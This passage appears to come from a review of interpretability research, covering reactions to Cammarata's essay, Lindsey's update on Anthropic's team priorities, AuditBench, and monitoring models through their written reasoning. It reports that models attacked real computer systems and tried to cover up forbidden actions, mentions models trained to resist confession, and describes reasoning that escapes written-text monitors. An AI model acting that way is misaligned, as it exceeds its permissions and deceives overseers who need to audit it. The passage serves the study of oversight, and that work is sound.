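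Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who hoped it would help turn alignment into a normal science, and an observer who noticed that people outside interpretability were the most excited, while specialists thought the work was merely fine. thezvi considers the work an important advance but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. The reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott would be much stronger if investigators who read neurons beat those with the best chat-based tools on a benchmark such as AuditBench, with models trained to resist confession.

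Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading promoters of full mechanistic explanation, has moved closer to the pragmatic position. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly at a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, built up from interpretable components, but that this has proved difficult. Over the past year the team has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Translating activations into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. But Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

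Lindsey agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott that progress toward full explanation has been slow, but he doesn't accept that the effort was misguided. The reasons he gives for the change are mostly practical. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A translation can suggest an answer, but investigators still have to confirm it by other means.

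Lindsey also expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tools that did best on AuditBench worked by getting Llama models to write something that revealed their training. If newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, those tools could lose some of their lead over tools that look inside the model, even if the latter don't improve.
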